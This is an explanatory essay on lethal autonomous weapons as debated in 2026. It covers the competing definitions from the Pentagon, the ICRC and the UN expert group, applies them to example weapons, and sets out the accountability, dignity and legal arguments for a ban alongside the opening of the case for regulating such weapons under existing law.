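# Lethal autonomous weapons and the requirement that a human decide to fire: the debate in 2026

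## What counts as an autonomous weapon and as a human decision to fire

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a further human decision once a person has launched it or switched it on. A few kinds have been in service for decades, including ship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles and munitions that circle over an area until an enemy radar starts transmitting, then dive into it. Cheap drones and image-recognition software have made it possible to build similar weapons for use against vehicles and people. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether to prohibit such weapons, restrict them or leave them to existing law. Most states favour a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report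 in The New Indian Express. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, told the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has also used since 2025) that today's models are not ready to select and attack targets without a human decision.

People in this debate do not agree on what "autonomous" means, a central complaint of Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Some use the word to describe what a weapon is technically able to do, while others use it to describe what its users permit it to do.

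### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, which they call the kill chain. The number of steps varies between manuals, and this section uses six. Suppose an enemy tank is at the edge of a wood.

- **Find:** a drone's camera or a radar picks up an object there.
- **Identify:** a person or a piece of software works out that the object is a tank, and an enemy one.
- **Select:** out of everything in view, this tank becomes the thing to attack.
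- **Approve:** a commander agrees to the attack, after considering who else is near the wood and what the force's own orders on shooting allow.
- **Fire:** the weapon leaves its launcher and flies to the tank.
- **Assess:** somebody checks whether the tank is out of action, whether the strike hurt anyone else and whether to fire again.

Machines can do every step except approval. Approving an attack, in the sense that matters here, requires someone who can be held responsible for it, which software cannot be. Software that goes straight from selecting a target to firing skips the approval step.

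Even when a weapon selects its own target, a person has decided to deploy it. The commander who launches a radar-hunting munition, for example, chooses the area, the time and the type of radar. A human firing decision is narrower, because a person decides to attack a particular target, such as one specific tank. With an ordinary missile, a person selects the target before launch, but a weapon that searches selects its target after launch, when it may be impossible to consult a person. Much of the dispute is about whether the decision to deploy can substitute for a decision to attack a particular target.

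Public discussion mostly uses three phrases to describe human control over a weapon. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and nobody can intervene. These phrases are convenient but imprecise. For example, "on the loop" covers both an operator with a minute to decide and a clear video picture, and one with two seconds and a symbol on a radar screen.

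### Three definitions

Most discussions start from the American definition. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials cite as Directive 3000.09, applies the term "autonomous weapon system" to any weapon that, after a person has activated it, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. "Engage" here means attack. The 2012 version had "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new directive drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. People who treat these "on the loop" weapons as a middle category tend to miss this.

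The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group is a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a class, such as a model of tank. The weapon may track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator has chosen it. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the Pentagon has not precisely defined. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level varies with the setting.

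The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon in its 2021 position as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape and heat of a military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and does not know which it will be or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Under this definition a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines.

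The third definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. It also counts if its users can employ it merely to damage objects, so the word "lethal" barely narrows the definition.

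The functions to include in the definition were among the issues delegates debated most at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from a disarmament group. The chair's earlier text had only "select and engage", but the chair later restored "identify", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records. The wording matters because "and" makes each verb a further condition, so a weapon arguably falls outside the definition if a person does the identifying. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, has "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, the "or" makes a weapon autonomous if it does any one of these. Yet the bill also lists identifying potential targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so some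 weapons would be both.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on the text, AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how the group understood its characterization, and the United Nations has published an automatic transcript. The final wording depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but did not adopt them. In den Bosch also distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses what to attack. A weapon that chooses within a category still meets the characterization. The Pentagon draws a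 similar line between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

It is unclear how firmly states hold to this wording. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterization is merely descriptive. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

### Five weapons

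The table applies the three definitions to five kinds of weapon. The entries follow from the wording of each text and are not official rulings.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | Group of Governmental Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a chosen target | The target, before launch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Ship's automatic close-in gun | To turn on automatic mode, and whether to stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Inside |
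| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Area, time and type of radar | Autonomous | Autonomous | Inside |
| Drone that locks on after an operator picks the target | The target, on a screen | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside, unless it is also able to select for itself |
| Drone that searches an area for people | Area, time and target profile | Autonomous | Autonomous | Inside |

Guided missiles are often easy to classify, but some leave the launcher before their seekers have detected anything. They fly to where the target should be, then switch on the seeker and home in on what it detects. The Pentagon counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. Only aim and timing link the crew's choice to the object the missile hits, because the missile has no record of which object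 the crew meant. If a tank has driven off and a bus has taken its place, the missile could home in on the bus.

The American Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon, is the usual example of a close-in gun. In automatic mode its radar detects an incoming object, a computer checks the object's speed and course, and the gun opens fire, all within seconds, though a sailor can halt it. The Pentagon exempts such supervised weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, as long as they defend crewed ships or bases against objects and not people. The Geneva definition has no such exception, although the December 2025 draft left room to exclude certain types of system later.

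Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, is the standard example of a radar-hunting weapon. Its operator sends it to an area, where it circles until its seeker detects the right type of radar signal, then dives at the source. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The qualifier is reasonable because whether the operator or the Harpy selects the target depends on the circumstances of the launch. If reconnaissance had already located one radar and no other was in range, launching a Harpy at it would look much like firing a missile at a chosen target. But when it is launched over a region with unknown radars, the Harpy selects the target itself.

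The operator of a lock-on drone marks a vehicle on a video feed, and software aboard the drone keeps the vehicle centred in the image while the drone flies the last stretch. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target after the data link failed, though operators piloted them until the final dive. In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters with comparable software against airfields deep in Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the signal. In such strikes, a human decided to fire but could not cancel the attack once the signal was lost.

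The definitions agree on drones that search for people, but it is hard to find out what happened in a particular attack. An observer on the ground cannot tell whether a drone selected its own victim or flew on after its operator had chosen one. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that an operator carries out its precision strikes. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian munition deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly find and attack targets by itself where jamming blocks radio control.

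### Weapons able to do more than their users allow

The sharpest disagreement is over weapons that could operate autonomously but that armed forces use semi-autonomously. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril has advertised them as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on each target, which means a human is "in the loop".

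A drone that can select targets itself, but is meant to engage only those an operator has selected, fits two definitions in Directive 3000.09. It is autonomous because it "can" select targets, and semi-autonomous because it is "intended" to engage only the operator's selections. The Pentagon exempts a weapon from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to act autonomously. In den Bosch reads the Geneva text as considering only capability, which would cover the drone however cautiously its operators use it. The ICRC's wording describes what happens in a strike, and under that wording an operator who approves the target has chosen it.

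Inspectors could in principle apply a capability test to the weapon itself, but the test also covers drones whose operators approve every shot, and a software update can change the result overnight. A test of actual use is closer to what critics object to, but it depends on orders and settings that outsiders rarely see. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegation backed a British proposal during the drafting to keep the word "can" in the characterization. Without a word like that, the text might have covered only weapons that in fact operate alone.

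The idea of a specific target group is also hard to apply. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The swarm was semi-autonomous at launch because a person had selected the formation. The directive leaves open whether it is still semi-autonomous when it starts searching the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation.

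### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and its duties fall on states and people, not machines. States accepted both points in Geneva, in the text of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). Three rules of humanitarian law come up constantly in the debate.

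Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. A related rule forbids attacking soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. Killing a single sniper would not normally justify destroying an apartment block full of families, but there is no formula for less clear cases. Precautions in attack are the practical steps of checking that the target is what it seems, choosing a weapon and a moment that spare civilians, warning them where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive.

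Distinction matters most when someone identifies and selects the target, and proportionality when someone approves the strike. If the weapon selects targets after launch, a commander has to make both judgments in advance, for every target it might meet in that area and time. This is manageable against missiles at sea, because hardly anything civilian flies at a warship that fast. It is harder over land, where a Harpy's seeker can detect a radar but not the school beside it. Distinction is hardest for a drone that searches for people, because whether someone is a fighter, a farmer with a tool or a soldier surrendering often depends more on conduct and surroundings than on shape. To make the effects foreseeable to those responsible, the December 2025 draft would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system may carry out alone.

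### Three uses of AI

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence in the current sense. The Phalanx and the Harpy entered service long before today's image-recognition models. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, complained that debate had often conflated autonomy with AI, and welcomed the 2023 directive for separating them. AI is also used at different stages of an attack.

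The narrowest use of AI in a weapon is onboard image recognition. Engineers train a fairly small model on labelled pictures. Given a frame of video, it returns a label such as "tank", a position in the picture and a confidence score. The model runs on a chip in the drone, so it still works when the drone's radio link is jammed. The same model can be used in a drone that locks on to a target an operator has chosen or in one that searches for targets by itself. The weapon's autonomy depends on whether it responds to a label by messaging an operator or by diving at the target.

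Decision-support software at headquarters combines sources such as drone video and intercepted communications to propose or rank targets. A person then decides whether to attack. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI likewise treats autonomous weapons separately from the broader military uses of AI. Under these definitions, an army could take every target from a software-generated list without having any autonomous weapons. A person would still approve each strike, but the time available would limit how carefully they could review it.

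A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, could read reports, draw up a plan, and pass instructions to other software or to weapons. Scale AI calls the use of systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps "agentic warfare". According to Just Security, it is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's scheme, which attaches autonomy to a weapon system, because a model in a data centre might select the target while the drone only flies to coordinates. The Geneva text may fit such systems better, since a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components could include a model on a distant server. Anthropic's objection of February 2026 was about frontier models and has little bearing on a recognition chip in a drone.

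### How the debate began

The Pentagon issued the first Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported a week later. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it and later annotated its successor in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). In the same week as the first directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch then described the directive as the world's first moratorium on such weapons. Kahn calls this a misreading, because the directive added a review for certain weapons and prohibited none. Kahn also thinks the misreading contributed to the founding of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has campaigned for a ban since 2013. States in the CCW agreed in 2013 to take up the subject and held their first meeting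 of experts in May 2014. After two more meetings, they decided in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017 and did not agree on which weapons it was discussing until September 2026.

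## The case for prohibiting weapons that attack without a human decision

Most people who want a treaty on autonomous weapons want to ban only some of them. Human Rights Watch called in 2012 for a ban on every fully autonomous weapon, but campaigners have since moved towards a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some and restrict the rest. The aim is to stop the most unacceptable ones, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Under such a treaty, a navy could keep the automatic guns that shoot down missiles, but nobody could build a drone that searches for people to attack.

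Campaign groups ask for much the same. The *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 members and partners, called for a treaty that ensures "meaningful human control" over force and "rejects the automation of killing". Article 36 (2024), a British group that helped to frame the idea of meaningful human control, would ban systems that target people directly and place duties on the users of all others. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026).

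Supporters agree more about the treaty than about the reasons for it. Some of their reasons would justify a wider or narrower ban than the one they propose.

### Who answers for a killing

The best-known version of the accountability argument comes from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not made a mistake. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime for this, and Sparrow asked whom they should charge here. His argument has five steps:

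1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is not fair to hold the programmers responsible. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is not fair to hold the commander responsible, because the commander's orders influence the machine's choice of target without determining it.
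4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so an army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defended the first step by arguing that someone who accepts responsibility for killing an enemy shows that the enemy's life had some worth, and that the bereaved are entitled to know who killed their relative and why. He also made the practical argument that courts cannot punish war crimes if they cannot identify the culprits, which gives armies less reason to avoid committing them. On the fourth step, he allowed that a future machine might really suffer, but said it would then be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. He compared machines short of that point to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to punish. Philosophers call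 the resulting lack of anyone to hold responsible the "responsibility gap".

The usual reply is that a commander is responsible for deploying the weapon, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow found this odd, because armies buy these weapons for their supposed ability to choose targets well. But the reply works for any weapon whose behaviour is known. Suppose tests show that a munition mistakes a civilian truck for a military one once in fifty encounters. An officer who launches it over a busy road has accepted that risk and can fairly be held responsible for the result. If nobody has tested the munition, launching it is reckless, and the officer can be held responsible for that. The reply does not cover a careful officer whose well-tested weapon does something nobody had reason to expect. Sparrow accepted that accidents with no culprit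 happen in every war, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

He also limited the argument to machines more independent than those of 2007, which he considered comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. It therefore excludes the Phalanx and the Harpy and applies only to machines that learn and form their own aims, which a sensible army would hesitate to buy even without a ban.

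Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, assigned responsibility across the whole chain of command instead of to a single culprit. This fits how armies work, since one officer approves a weapon, another writes the orders for its use and a third launches it. But each may hold too small a share of the responsibility for a court to convict. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so people who were merely careless may escape punishment.

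States are responsible for what their forces do even if no individual is guilty. The United Nations and ICRC's 2023 *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General* restated that both states and individuals remain accountable for violations. A state whose drone kills surrendering soldiers would owe reparation even if its officers had been careful. That is a good answer to the worry that no one would be liable. It is less help to a family that wants to know who made the decision, and a foreign family may have no court in which to bring a claim. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* lists the right to a remedy among the rights that fully autonomous weapons threaten.

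The ICRC wants prohibitions but rejects Sparrow's third step. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and stays accountable for it. If so, any accountability gap is practical, and armies can narrow it by testing weapons, keeping records of each strike and naming the officer in charge. The accountability argument is a good reason to require these measures, but a weak reason to ban a weapon whose users can predict what it will do.

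### Whether a machine may choose who dies

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, took up a different objection as the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) warned that autonomous weapons could blur the distinction between weapons and warriors, because a weapon would make decisions about its own use. He asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using one. Stop Killer Robots (2013) quoted one of the report's reasons for objecting, that machines lack "morality and mortality".

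Heyns was more cautious than many who cite him. His report also presented the opposing view that such weapons might make war more humane, and that rejecting them could then mean failing to protect life. He asked states to adopt national moratoria, and in a statement that Lawfare reproduced, he called for a "global pause" to allow discussion.

In 2012, the American philosopher Peter Asaro compared the decision to kill to a trial. Due process entitles an accused person to have a human consider the case, and Asaro held that nobody should lose their life without similar consideration. The comparison is imperfect, because soldiers in war never get a hearing. The law of war lets one side kill the other's soldiers for being soldiers, unless they have surrendered or are out of action.

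The ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* argues that killing by a machine process undermines both the human agency of the person who uses force and the dignity of the person who dies. Guterres and Spoljaric called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

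The obvious objection is that shells and mines do not deliberate either. Gunners who fire at a map reference seldom see the people they kill, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) based the case against autonomous weapons on respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply with the same main title, argued that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory and cannot support a moral difference.

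Most supporters of the dignity argument also oppose anti-personnel mines, so mines are not much of a problem for it. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that part of what is wrong with mines is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Artillery is a harder case for the argument. An officer who orders a barrage has at least decided to attack that place at that moment, usually because of who is there. When a drone searches an area for people, nobody has decided anything about the particular person it finds. But the difference is small if the officer is shelling a wood on a guess that troops are hiding in it.

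The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Human soldiers kill for pay, out of fear or because their friends are relying on them, and whether a killing is legal under the law of war does not depend on which of these motives the soldier had.

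The dignity argument also implies rejecting a drone even if it would kill fewer bystanders than infantry. Supporters can accept the extra deaths, as some opponents of torture would refuse to torture even to save lives. Their position then rests on a moral conviction, which data on how well the machines perform can neither confirm nor refute.

### Judgments the law asks of people

The ICRC's legal argument starts from the wording of the rules, which place several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reads this to mean that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine process. In its view, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person is certain to assess the attack. On this view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the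 weapon might make would be lawful.

The ICRC considers this close to impossible for attacks on people. States have not agreed on a way to surrender. France and Belgium are among those that take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it to mean a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to fire it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave incoherently or stagger towards the enemy for help. Sending out a swarm that cannot recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers could amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

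Judging whether a civilian may be attacked is no easier. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, a theft that would look the same on camera whatever his purpose. If he means to sell the weapons for himself, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and loses that protection while he does so.

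Proportionality also depends on the value of the target, which changes during a battle. Destroying a radar may save several aircrews an hour before an air raid but achieve very little afterwards. In the ICRC's view, a commander who sends loitering munitions against radars as part of one concerted attack on an air-defence network may judge each strike in light of the whole attack. For unconnected strikes, the commander must have a separate justification for each one before launch.

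Critics can point out that people judge these matters badly too, and that a gunner twenty kilometres away cannot see a white flag. The ICRC has a good answer to the point about gunners. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so an army cannot excuse itself by saying that its drone was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon would have let someone call off the strike, the law may require the army to use it. The ICRC's claim that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender is less certain, because it is partly a forecast about technology that better software could prove wrong.

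The ICRC does not claim that existing law bans all autonomous weapons. Its 2024 submission says the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control of the weapon at every stage. On that reading, the legal argument is strong against a drone that hunts people in a town but weak against a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. This position also raises the question of why states need a treaty if the law already forbids the worst uses. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the existing rules imply, and that without an agreed text each state will judge its weapons by its own interpretation.

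### Mass force without soldiers

Governments have always needed many people to use force on a large scale, and those people can refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A ruler with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer people who could refuse as Xu did. Remote-controlled drones still need roughly one pilot each, which limits how many an army can fly at once, but one person could launch thousands of drones that find their own targets.

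Heyns warned that states could use such weapons to suppress domestic enemies, terrorise the population and put down demonstrations. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police could acquire anti-personnel weapons developed by armies, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC expects armed groups and criminals to obtain them too. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post on the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026) draws on humanitarian work in the Global South and predicts that the people least able to make such weapons or defend themselves against them will suffer most.

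Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has often been a poor safeguard. Xu's superiors replaced him, and the army still entered Beijing. Soldiers who can refuse an order can also commit massacres that nobody ordered. An autonomous force would still need technicians and suppliers, some of whom might refuse to help. A small number of people can already kill many others with bombers or artillery, but they need infantry to hold a city, and cheap drones that could tell one person from another might do some of the infantry's work.

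A treaty on the conduct of war would achieve only part of what supporters of this argument want. The CCW covers armed conflict but not riots and similar disturbances, so a ban on use under it would not bind police facing a crowd. A ban on manufacture would do more, because it would make the weapons harder for police and criminals to buy. The ICRC's 2024 draft would have prohibited developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The sentence the ICRC asked governments to insert in August 2026 covers only development and use.

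### What the ICRC would prohibit and restrict

One of the ICRC's two proposed prohibitions covers unpredictable weapons, whose use it compares to firing blind. Under the 2024 wording, a user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, especially what will cause it to apply force. The user must also be able to predict the weapon's effects and limit them as the law requires. A weapon that fails either requirement would be illegal.

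When the ICRC first proposed this in 2021, Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that the debate would turn to what counts as "unpredictable", which is still unsettled. The ICRC considers weapons that use machine learning, and certain swarms, likely to be unpredictable. It worries most about weapons whose functioning changes after an attack has begun. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the recognition model before launch, but even then they often cannot explain why the model labels one shape a tank and another a tractor. If the rule requires them to explain each label, it would prohibit most weapons that use modern image recognition. If they need only know from tests what triggers the weapon and how often it errs, many could be permitted.

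The other prohibition would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording is close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Because the prohibition would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way, an army could not evade it by setting an anti-vehicle drone to attack infantry.

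Autonomous weapons that escape both prohibitions would have to stay within these limits:

| Limit | What the ICRC proposes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships | They are unlikely to become civilian between launch and strike |
| Area and duration | A restricted zone and a restricted time | The user has fewer changes to foresee |
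| Scale | A maximum number of attacks | The user has fewer possible strikes to assess |
| Situation | Only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Chance encounters are less likely to kill civilians |
| Supervision | A person who can watch, intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible; otherwise a mechanism that destroys or disables it | Someone can cancel an unlawful attack, or the weapon stops being a danger |

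The position paper gives no figures for area, time or number of attacks. The treaty on cluster munitions, which the ICRC cites as a precedent, does include a figure. One condition for exemption from its ban is that a weapon contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Figures would be harder to choose for autonomous weapons, because a weapon operating for an hour over open sea carries less risk than one operating for a minute over a market.

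The limit on targets would exclude many things that are lawful targets only for a time, such as hills, hotels and bridges that qualify because of where they are or how the enemy uses them. The ICRC describes a bus that carries troops to the front and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It also warns that a munition set to attack the enemy's converted utility trucks could hit similar trucks full of fleeing families. A Harpy could still attack radars in an empty desert, but not in a city. Armies that want autonomous weapons for attacking infantry and supply vehicles would lose most of what they want, which is largely the purpose of the proposal.

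The ICRC treats people separately from objects for legal, historical and ethical reasons. The legal reason is that a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, whereas a tank is still a military target when its engine fails. The historical reason is that states have banned anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers but left anti-vehicle mines and lasers for use against equipment legal. The ethical reason is dignity, which does not fit the proposal well. A munition that recognises a tank by its shape also kills the crew without anyone having considered them as individuals, yet the ICRC would permit that attack. The legal reason explains the distinction between people and objects much better than dignity does.

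Both sides can draw on the history of mines. States restricted mines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996, and in 1997 most of them decided that restrictions on anti-personnel mines had failed and banned these mines altogether. The number of victims then fell greatly. But major military powers never joined the ban, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The ICRC prefers the example of blinding lasers, which states prohibited in 1995 before any army had fielded them. That precedent is becoming harder to follow, because reports about the Kargu-2 and the V2U suggest that anti-personnel autonomous weapons may already exist. Amnesty International told Common Dreams that autonomous weapons are "no longer a hypothetical future threat" (*Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict*, 2026).

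The draft report before the Group of Governmental Experts in August 2026 did not ban anti-personnel weapons or limit targets to objects that are military by nature, although the December 2025 draft had included the limit on targets. The ICRC asked states to add both restrictions but judged the draft strong enough to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch took a similar view of the adopted text in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

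### If the machine never misidentified a target

Suppose a drone never mistook a bus for a tank or a farmer for a soldier, though real drones are far from that standard. The objection that autonomous weapons hit the wrong targets would disappear, and so would most of the accountability argument. A commander who ordered an attack on tanks, and whose drones struck only tanks, would have as much control over the outcome as commanders have ever had. Sparrow's example of the surrendering column would remain a problem, because the machine in it correctly identified the people it bombed.

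Identifying every target correctly would not settle the legal argument. A man who has just surrendered is still an enemy soldier, but attacking him is illegal. Nor does identifying a soldier help anyone decide whether destroying his truck is worth the harm to the family beside it. The machine would also have to judge surrender and proportionality as well as a careful officer does. If it could, the results of its attacks would be lawful, and the ICRC's remaining objection would be that the law assigns these judgments to people. An officer might fairly answer that relying on a machine with a flawless record is itself a sound judgment. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would also have the strange effect of outlawing a flawless machine if nobody could explain how it worked.

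The dignity argument would still hold if these weapons never hit the wrong person, because Heyns framed it to apply however well they perform. The worry about governments using mass force without soldiers would grow, because a government that wanted to kill its opponents would find such a drone more useful than one that sometimes hit the wrong person.

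## The case for permitting autonomous weapons under existing law

Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the rules for other weapons already cover them, a view that Russia and the United States share, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught international law at the US Naval War College, made the legal argument in detail in *Out of the Loop*, soon after Human Rights Watch first called for a ban. American diplomats have since developed it in papers for the Geneva talks, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, has defended it in the press. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued separately that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

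### Illegal weapons and illegal uses

Schmitt and Thurnher accused Human Rights Watch of confusing whether a weapon is illegal in itself with whether somebody has used it illegally. For example, a rifle is legal, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime.

Few weapons are illegal in themselves. The law bans weapons that cause suffering with no military purpose, that nobody can aim at a military target, or whose effects nobody can contain, such as a contagious disease. None of these bans depends on whether a person or a machine selects the target. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. Firing them at cities was illegal because they were too inaccurate to hit the military targets there, but the missile itself was not an illegal weapon because it could legally be fired at troops in open desert.

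By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers would be legal to use where there are no civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher gave the examples of targeting a tank formation in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. The weapon would need a short range or a programmed boundary to keep it out of inhabited areas, and arguably a time limit too. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would be illegal if it could not distinguish fighters from civilians.

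The desert example covers only the risk to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher noted that the law already forbids attacking a soldier who surrenders there, but they did not explain how a weapon that cannot recognise a surrender would avoid attacking him.

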